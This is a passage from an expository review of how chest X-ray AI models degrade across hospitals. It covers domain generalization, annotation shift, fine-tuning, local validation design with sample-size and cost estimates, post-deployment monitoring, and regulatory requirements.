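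*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compared ordinary training with seven methods meant to produce models that work at unseen hospitals. The researchers trained on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert and tested on PadChest. The table shows the AUCs when the researchers chose each model's settings using only data from the training hospitals.

| Model tested on PadChest | Pneumonia | Average of eight labels |
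|---|---|---|
| Trained on PadChest | 0.841 | 0.894 |
| Ordinary training on the American data | 0.718 | 0.862 |
| Best of the seven methods | 0.756 | 0.857 |
| Worst of the seven methods | 0.600 | 0.794 |

CORAL, the best method for pneumonia, matches the correlations between features across hospitals. Its gain of 0.038 on pneumonia is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of ordinary training, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training on the eight labels together.

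The researchers also created a shortcut by discarding images until 20% of the men but only 2% of the women in MIMIC-CXR had pneumonia. They created a weaker version of this link in CheXpert and made the rates equal for men and women in PadChest. On PadChest, ordinary training now scored 0.640 and the best method scored 0.653, while a model trained on PadChest itself scored 0.840. The methods therefore did little to correct the kind of problem they were designed to solve.

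Other methods also use unlabelled images from the new hospital. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on brain MRI, chest X-rays and retinal images, training more than 80,000 models. When they used the new site's labels to choose the best model for each task, average accuracy was 84.5%, close to the 87.5% of models trained on those labels. But a hospital without labels can't tell which model is best. The researchers tried 13 ways of choosing without labels, and even the most successful choices fell an average of 6.4 points short. The largest gap, 10.6 points, was for a move to children's chest X-rays.

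Those figures are optimistic, because the researchers needed the labels to find out which selection rule worked best for each task. Adaptation could still be worthwhile. In one transfer between two Alzheimer's datasets, the most successful rule chose a model with 85.7% accuracy from the adapted models and one with 80.9% from the unadapted models. The best available model reached 93.2%. Combining the models chosen for each method or labelling a few images from the new site narrowed the gap between the chosen and best models, but did not close it.

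**Augmentation** requires no data from the new hospital. The developer makes random changes to the training images, such as rotating them or altering the contrast, and leaves the labels unchanged. Castro and colleagues point out that this adds information about p(x|y) but none about p(y). Augmentation should therefore help with acquisition shift, if the changes resemble real differences between scanners and don't hide the disease.

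*Noise Injection* (Mai and Hall, 2025) added four kinds of visual noise to 509 Spanish X-rays while training a model to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia. The AUC on images from other sources rose from 0.827 to 0.879 and the internal AUC fell from 0.886 to 0.858, which together shrank the gap between them from 0.060 to 0.021. When the COVID-19 and pneumonia images came from unrelated hospital networks, noise helped but a large gap remained. In that case the model can infer the label from the source, and a little noise probably doesn't hide the source.

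### Pooling hospitals

Training on images from several hospitals exposes a model to more kinds of scanners and patients. But if disease rates differ between the hospitals, the model can also learn to use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut for predicting disease.

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this outweighs the benefit. For each pair of the four public datasets and each of nine labels, the study compared networks trained on data from one hospital with networks trained on data from both, and tested them all on patients from both. It split the test patients into four groups, those with and without the finding at each hospital, and recorded the accuracy in the worst group. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

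In 37 of those 47 comparisons, accuracy rose among patients who would be classified correctly from their hospital alone and fell among the rest. This is good evidence of a shortcut, but the shortcut may not explain the whole loss, because accuracy also depends on the cut-off. The median accuracy in the worst group was 0.16 for pneumonia, and adding a hospital with little disease could push sick patients' scores below the cut-off without changing their order. The extra data almost always helped with cardiomegaly, which is easier to see.

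One remedy is to give both hospitals the same rate of disease by discarding healthy patients from the one with less. This improved on plain pooling in 45 of the 47 cases, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33 of them. It also made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where plain pooling had helped, probably because it discards data. Matching ChestX-ray14 to Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% would leave about 1,350 images with pneumonia and 2,600 without, a loss of more than 96% of the dataset.

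Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, balanced the number of images from each hospital instead. They trained on two datasets and tested on a third. Drawing equal numbers from both at every training step raised the average AUC from 0.82 to 0.86. It isn't clear why, since the two datasets were the same size and random draws would already have been nearly equal. The method also doesn't change each hospital's disease rate, so the model can still use the shortcut. Three of the four findings they tested were cardiomegaly, edema and effusion, which transfer well without correction.

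Neither kind of balancing changes what a label means. If one hospital labels a faint patch pneumonia and another labels the same kind of patch atelectasis, a network trained on data from both either learns a compromise between the two labels or learns to recognise the hospital and apply its labelling rule.

### Should a hospital retrain the model on its own data?

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on local images and labels, has produced the best test results of any remedy. On PadChest, the locally trained network outperformed every network from the American hospitals.

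*On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues) argues against local training because it probably only teaches the model local biases, "which may not match the reality in the images". The local test has the same biases, so a model scores higher by learning them. For example, if the labelling software turns "no focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" into a positive label, a fine-tuned model will learn to flag the kind of patient about whom radiologists write that sentence, and its AUC on the local test will go up.

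A tool has to fit the place where people use it. Doctors at a hospital know what their own radiologists mean by "consolidation", and a program that uses the word differently could mislead them. A hospital may also have good reasons for its threshold, such as how quickly it can arrange a CT scan. Much of what a model learns locally is what the local scanner's images look like and how common each disease is, which isn't bias.

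Each side is partly right, because fine-tuning can teach a network the scanner's characteristics, which is useful, and the labeller's mistakes, which is harmful. They mainly disagree about local thresholds and definitions. The Cambridge results offer some support for both. Fine-tuning improved five networks when measured against both report and image labels, but made another worse on consolidation against the image labels.

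A better test would be to fine-tune the same model twice on the same local images, once with labels from the local reports and once with labels from an outside panel. The panel's labels can teach the model about the scanner and the patients but not about local wording. If both versions predicted the local reports equally well, the improvement would have come from the images. If only the version trained on local reports improved, it would have learned how the hospital labels its images. Researchers could then compare both versions against evidence independent of the X-ray report, such as CT scans. If the local version matched the CT scans better, that would support fitting the tool to local practice, while a worse match would support the objection.

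### Why annotation shift has no general correction

Castro and colleagues say that annotation shift has no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed. In the earlier example, two hospitals label the same 1,000 images for opacity, and A labels 300 positive while B labels 180 positive. At least three mechanisms could produce this difference, and each needs a different correction.

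| What B's radiologists do | Correction to a model trained at A |
|---|---|
| Overlook 40% of A's positives at random | Multiply every probability by 0.6 |
| Use a stricter threshold | Raise the cut-off |
| Leave out some of A's positives and include edema | Retrain, because the images are in the wrong order |

The images and the number of positives are the same in all three cases. Without labels from B for particular images, there is no way to determine which correction to apply. Always applying the same correction would be wrong in the other two cases.

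Like the monitoring software, any method that uses only A's labels and B's images would give the same result whatever B's radiologists wrote. Prevalence correction, feature matching and augmentation all take the meaning of the labels from A. Abdelsamea and colleagues hope that methods based on cause and effect will work better, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows when these methods can find stable relationships if scanners, diseases and labelling practices all change together.

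### Methods aimed at the labels

If five radiologists label each training image, a model can learn the fraction who called it positive instead of the majority's answer. It would then give about 0.4 to images that two of the five call positive, and a hospital with a stricter threshold could choose a cut-off of 0.8. This assumes that the new hospital's radiologists differ from the five only in their threshold. If the five share one definition of opacity and the new hospital uses another, their votes won't correct for the difference.

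**An output for each source.** Cohen, Hashir and colleagues suggest estimating p(y|x, c), the probability of label y given image x and the circumstances c that affect the label, instead of p(y|x). The simplest version gives a network a separate output for each dataset. They would name an output "NIH Pneumonia" rather than "pneumonia", and show doctors several such predictions with a note on where each came from. These names take almost no work to add and show users that the meaning of "pneumonia" depends on the dataset, but they don't make the model more accurate. Doctors must still decide what to do when "NIH pneumonia" is likely and "PadChest pneumonia" isn't.

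A new hospital has no output of its own, so someone has to choose one for it. *CARL-CXR* (Kavitha, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. The system keeps a shared image network fixed and adds a small module and a set of outputs for each dataset, first MIMIC-CXR and then CheXpert. Adding CheXpert lowered the average AUC on MIMIC-CXR only from 0.752 to 0.740, so the system can add new hospitals with little loss of performance on old ones. A selector predicts which dataset an image came from and uses that dataset's outputs. Averaged over the two datasets, it was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

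Even a perfect selector would choose c from the image, so the final prediction would still depend on the image alone. A new hospital with Stanford's scanners and Boston's reporting habits would get Stanford's outputs. The experiment is also a weak test of whether separate outputs help with annotation shift, because the CheXpert labeller labelled both datasets.

**Partial relabelling** is the remedy Castro and colleagues propose, though they call it tedious and time-consuming. The new hospital's radiologists label some of the original images, and the developer works out how their labels differ from the original ones. If B's radiologists relabelled 100 of A's positives and kept 60 as positive, the share they would keep across all of A's positives would probably lie between 50% and 70%. A sample of that size is enough to estimate one number, but learning a different definition takes more images,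 including enough showing each finding on which the hospitals might disagree, such as edema.

Relabelling also assumes that radiologists label old images the same way they would label images of their own patients. If they don't have the patient's history and earlier films, the labels they give for research may differ from what they would write in a clinical report.

### Do large pretrained models change this?

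Foundation models are large networks that developers train on huge collections of images, often without labels, and then adapt to particular tasks. They should be less sensitive to differences between scanners and patients, because their training images include more of this variation.

In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) compared six foundation models with two older networks. They adapted each model to predict five labels using about 12,000 adult chest X-rays, then tested it on other adults and on children. The table shows the average AUCs for five of the eight models after further training of the whole network.

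| Model | First trained on | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (older network) | Everyday photographs | 0.884 | 0.664 |
| DINOv2 | Everyday photographs | 0.847 | 0.711 |
| BioViL-T | Chest X-rays and reports | 0.879 | 0.682 |
| MedCLIP | Medical images and text | 0.924 | 0.765 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays without reports | 0.932 | 0.788 |

Every model's score fell by more than 0.10, but the best foundation models started higher and fell less than the older networks. The kind of pretraining seems to matter, because RAD-DINO and DINOv2 have the same design and size, yet when the researchers trained only the last layer, RAD-DINO scored 0.792 on children and DINOv2 scored 0.572. Pretraining on medical images wasn't enough by itself, since BioViL-T scored 0.392 on the same test, which is worse than guessing.

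Training more of the network on adult data improved some models' performance on children and worsened that of others. On average, the AUC for children rose from 0.607 with only the last layer trained to 0.690 with the whole network trained. MedCLIP's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.765, and RAD-DINO's hardly changed.

The adult and children's datasets also differ in how they were labelled. Three radiologists labelled each adult training image, and Inácio and colleagues counted a finding as present if any of them reported it. One radiologist labelled each child's image. If each radiologist has a 30% chance of calling a faint patch pneumonia, the patch gets a positive label 66% of the time under the adult rule and 30% under the children's. The researchers also merged three of the children's diagnoses into "pneumonia" and dropped others that had no adult equivalent. Some of the loss could therefore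 be annotation shift, which better image features wouldn't prevent.

Earlier results suggest that the loss needn't be this large. Inácio and colleagues cite a study in which an adult-trained network's AUC for pneumonia fell from 0.95 to 0.82 in children. In another, adapting the network with unlabelled images of children raised the AUC from 0.893 to 0.963. This may work well when the label means much the same in both groups, but a hospital would still have to choose the right model without labels.

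Pretraining gives a model better features, but the last layer still learns what "pneumonia" means from the labels in its training data. At Cambridge, the ranking of ten fine-tuned vision-language models for atelectasis depended heavily on whether the labels came from images or reports. A model that also accepts text could in principle be given a hospital's written definition of each finding, which would be another way to supply the c in p(y|x, c). Inácio and colleagues used only the image networks of their models, so they didn't test this idea. This approach would work only where radiologists follow the written definition.

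## How can a hospital measure these shifts before relying on a model?

At four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, the same chest X-ray program detected from 69% to 91% of pleural effusions. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reports this range but can't attribute it to a cause, because the hospitals had different patients, machines and labelling teams. Each team agreed on its labels together, so the researchers couldn't calculate how often its members would have disagreed if they had read the X-rays separately. The program also gave only yes-or-no answers, so they couldn't check whether another cut-off would have worked better. A hospital that plans its own test can avoid most of these problems.

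### A test that separates the causes

The test has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent images, one per patient, and run the model on them without showing the results to anyone treating the patients. Keep the model's scores as well as its yes-or-no answers.
2. Have three radiologists label each image independently, without the report or the history, and keep all three answers.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen the images label the matching reports. If software produced the training labels, run it on these reports too.
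4. Record the scanner, the department, the view, the reason for the examination and any tubes or drains.
5. Have the same three radiologists label a few hundred images from the training hospital.

Fytas and colleagues did the second and third steps at Cambridge with two image readers, but two readers are too few to tell which is more reliable. When they applied Dawid–Skene estimation to the two readers' atelectasis labels, the estimated labels had a kappa of only 0.23 with the final labels. The fifth step may be the hardest to arrange, because a company that sells a model might not share its images.

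Each comparison keeps something fixed, so that a difference has fewer possible explanations.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist's labels and another's | Images | Ordinary disagreement |
| The three radiologists' labels and the training hospital's own image labels | Images | Annotation shift |
| Image labels and report labels | Patients | Reporting habits and clinical context |
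| A person's report labels and the software's | Reports | Labeller errors |
| Share of positives at each hospital | Radiologists | Prevalence shift |
| The model's AUC on each scanner | Radiologists, view and type of patient | Acquisition shift |
| Sensitivity with and without a drain | Radiologists | A shortcut |

The last three comparisons are less conclusive than the others. Hospitals don't assign patients to scanners at random, so the model may do worse on images from a ward scanner because those patients are sicker. Comparing patients from the same department who were X-rayed for the same reason helps, but doesn't remove every difference between them.

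Suppose a model's AUC against report labels is 0.86 at the training hospital and 0.76 at the new one. Against the three radiologists' labels, it is 0.87 and 0.85. The radiologists applied one standard to both hospitals, so differences in images and patients probably explain only about 0.02 of the 0.10 drop, and differences in the reports explain most of the rest. If the AUC instead fell by 0.10 against both kinds of label, the hospital should look at its scanners and patients first.

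### How many images it takes

To estimate a sensitivity p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number of positive cases needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

To estimate a sensitivity near 85% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 3.84 × 0.1275 / 0.0025, or 196, positive cases. With only 50, the margin would be 10 points. Comparing two scanners, each measured to within 5 points, takes 196 positive cases from each, and the margin on the difference in sensitivity is still 7 points.

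The number of images needed depends on how common the finding is. To include 196 positives, a random sample needs about 570 images at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% and about 16,000 at the NIH's rate of 1.2%. The table shows the estimated cost, assuming that labelling takes one minute per image and half a minute per report, and that a radiologist's time costs $200 an hour.

| | 34.2% positive | 1.2% positive |
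|---|---|---|
| Random images needed | 570 | 16,000 |
| Three readings of each image | 29 hours | 800 hours |
| Two readings of each report | 10 hours | 270 hours |
| Three readings of 400 images from the training hospital | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Approximate total | 60 hours, $12,000 | 1,100 hours, $220,000 |

A large hospital can manage the first total, but probably not the second. It can use one sample for every finding on the model's list, but the sample has to be large enough for the rarest one.

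### Enriched sampling

A hospital can reduce the number of images its radiologists need to read by including more that are likely to be positive. Suppose it has 20,000 recent X-rays, and either the model or the report suggests pneumonia in 600 of them. The radiologists read all 600, plus a random 1,000 of the other 19,400. They find pneumonia in 200 of the first group and two of the second. The model flagged 180 of those 200 and, by definition, neither of the two.

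Dividing 180 by 202 gives a sensitivity of 89%, which is too high because the radiologists read only a small part of the second group. Weighting each image by one divided by its chance of selection corrects this. Images in the first group count once and those in the second count 19.4 times, so the two missed cases in the second group represent about 39. The corrected sensitivity is 180 / (200 + 39), or 75%. Specificity and AUC need the same weights.

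Enrichment cuts the reading from 20,000 images to 1,600, but the sensitivity estimate is much less precise than the number of positives suggests. Chance alone could easily have produced none or five missed cases instead of two. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases in the second group is about 5 to 140, which puts the sensitivity between 53% and 88%. Reading more of the apparently normal images would narrow that range more than finding extra obvious cases would.

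In *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, Awais and Rehman (2026) suggest that hospitals monitor a model by sampling cases where it disagrees with the radiologist. This finds mistakes by either of them efficiently. For example, *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes 11 X-rays on which a program flagged a rib fracture that the report didn't mention. CT confirmed a fracture in seven. The researchers selected those 11 X-rays, so seven in 11 isn't an error rate. Checking only disagreements also never finds disease that both the model and the radiologist missed, so it can't measure sensitivity by itself.

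### What hospitals found, and what they changed

Recent local tests most often led to a new cut-off or setting. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026), seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester ran a commercial program silently before using it to decide which X-rays radiologists should read first. The program detects 124 findings, and each hospital must choose which of them make an X-ray urgent. The researchers measured sensitivity on 1,282 patients with known lung cancer and counted how many of 13,802 consecutive X-rays ordered by family doctors the program would move up the queue.

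| Findings that make an X-ray urgent | Cancers prioritised | Family doctors' X-rays prioritised |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 (chosen) | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Using two groups avoided the need to read thousands of normal X-rays. But the cancer group included only patients whose original report described an abnormality, so the 95.9% doesn't cover cancers that the radiologist missed. The researchers also assumed that 1% of the family doctors' patients had a detectable cancer. Changing this to 0.5% or 2% leaves the specificity near 79%, but changes the share of prioritised patients who have cancer from 4.4% to 2.2% or 8.9%.

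Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, used a similar design in Munich and found that inpatients and outpatients needed different cut-offs. At the manufacturer's cut-off, the program detected only 47% of pleural effusions in outpatients. A much lower cut-off raised this to 87%, but it also raised the share of outpatients flagged from 11% to 44%, although a radiologist who checked 200 of the outpatients found effusions in only 23.5%. For nodules in inpatients, a higher cut-off raised specificity from 68% to 82% without reducing sensitivity, but only 11 of the inpatients checked had a nodule.

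The Munich cut-offs also depend on how the researchers labelled the readings. They used a five-point scale and counted a finding as positive even if the reader called it "unlikely". A stricter rule would probably have led to different cut-offs. The study was retrospective, and the hospital didn't change the settings of a program in use.

Google's mammography program had flagged too many women at two London screening services. Raising the cut-off reduced the share flagged from 11.3% to 6.7% at one service and from 12.3% to 10.0% at the other. Kelly and colleagues had set the original cut-off using mammograms from 2016, seven years before the trial. The trial included only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, too few to estimate sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. A hospital can calculate the share of women flagged without knowing who has cancer, so this share can give an earlier warning.

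### Monitoring after installation

Monitoring can find failures unrelated to distribution shift. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the Mayo Clinic's 17 in-house imaging algorithms stopped receiving images. In one case, someone had changed the text description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the software no longer recognised it. Staff noticed because a weekly count fell to zero, and they corrected the routing rules. The hospital retired the other algorithm because it already had an alternative. The monitoring software also raises an alert when images arrive from a new model of scanner, which is simpler than detecting the scanner from the pixels.

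Moscow's health department monitored a commercial mammography program at 112 facilities. Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues report in *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025) that the program failed to analyse some or all of the images in 9.0% of examinations at first and 1.0% after updates. An expert also reviewed a random sample of 20 examinations a month in the first year and 80 a month in the second. Samples of this size can reveal frequent mistakes, but at the London trial's cancer rate, 80 mammograms would usually include at most one cancer. The program's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.91 on a test set of 100 women. Some of that gain may come from repeatedly testing new versions on the same small set, and two of the paper's authors work for the manufacturer.

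Small audits can make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that a program's sensitivity for blood clots in the lungs rose from 84.6% to 90.9% between two audits, and suggests that the program may have adapted to feedback. But the program analysed only 46 scans in the first audit and 40 in the second, so chance could easily explain the difference. Chance could also explain the fall in scans it couldn't process, from 13 of 59 to 6 of 46.

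Many hospitals do less than this. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants weren't monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were at an early stage. The others commonly compared the model's results with radiology reports by hand. With that comparison, a hospital can't distinguish a failing model from a change in how radiologists write.

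Monitoring becomes harder if a program reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, because there are no longer any radiologists' reports to compare with the program's. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the program calls normal. The paper also lists changes in diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the causes of declining performance. To measure those changes, the hospital could keep a fixed set of old images and have its current radiologists relabel some of them each year. Since the images stay the same, a consistent change in the labels would have to come from the radiologists.

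### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) still reviews most radiology AI before companies can sell it. In September 2026, it rejected a request by Harrison.ai to exempt some products from this review. The exemption would have applied to companies that already had a related product cleared and agreed to monitor the exempt products after sale. The decision covers four classes of radiology software, according to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*.

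The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their whole life is its most relevant document on the reference standard. In it, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they established the reference standard and, if clinicians set it, how much those clinicians' assessments varied. The FDA also recommends testing on data independent of the training data, and discusses plans for monitoring performance in use. It has put the final version on its "B-list" of planned guidance, which has lower priority than its A-list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October 2026 that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even in its final form.

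The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), lets a manufacturer describe future changes to a model and how it will test them, then make those changes without a new application. It doesn't give hospitals permission to retrain a product themselves. Awais and Rehman expect hospitals to test models locally, but warn that retraining one will almost always need the manufacturer's involvement and regulatory review. Whether a hospital may change a cut-off depends on the product. The FDA (2026) was still asking for views in August on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

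In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to support their claims with clinical evidence and to keep collecting data after sale. The AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to manage how their data is annotated and labelled, and to use data that reflects the setting where the system will be used. The AI Act's duties were due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay and change them.

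Great Britain has had stricter rules on monitoring devices after sale since June 2025, and these also apply to manufacturers. Hospitals in England must themselves follow DCB0160, an NHS standard that requires a safety case before they use new health software. Bramley and colleagues used their silent trial to help prepare one. The NHS is also evaluating chest AI at 63 sites, and the protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, lists missed cancers as a measure. But the evaluation will measure the accuracy of radiologists using the AI, so it won't show how well the model performs alone.

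None of these rules appears to require anyone to measure annotation shift. A manufacturer could describe its panel of radiologists in detail, report how often they disagreed and test the model at several hospitals, all without comparing the panel's labels with those of the radiologists who will use the product.

### What datasets leave out

Public datasets often lack the information needed for that comparison. Rafferty and Rajan note that most don't document exposure settings, other details of how the images were taken, or how researchers processed them. They recommend that each release name the scanner types and the labelling software, and give the software's version, its rules and how it handled uncertainty.

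Even expert labels can become unusable without a record of the exact text that was labelled. Experts labelled a small part of MIMIC-CXR by reading the reports, but Fytas and colleagues found that the text those experts had read didn't always match the reports in later releases. The team also couldn't always tell which section of a report a label came from, so they labelled the reports again.

Castro and colleagues list what a dataset's creators should record, including how they selected patients, which scanners and protocols the hospital used, the labelling policy and how reliable the labels are. Records of what each radiologist knew about the patient and which label they chose would also help a hospital measure annotation shift.

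Reporting checklists cover some of this. Under CLAIM, a checklist for papers on medical imaging AI, researchers should define the reference standard, describe the people who set it and report how much their labels varied. Under *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart imaging, they should decide in advance what drop in performance will trigger a change to the model, and look for the cause, such as an updated disease definition, before changing it.

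However, a study can follow a checklist without having made every relevant measurement. Vasilev and colleagues followed the CLAIM checklist but reported that they hadn't assessed variation between readers, because they included a mammogram only if both experts agreed on it.
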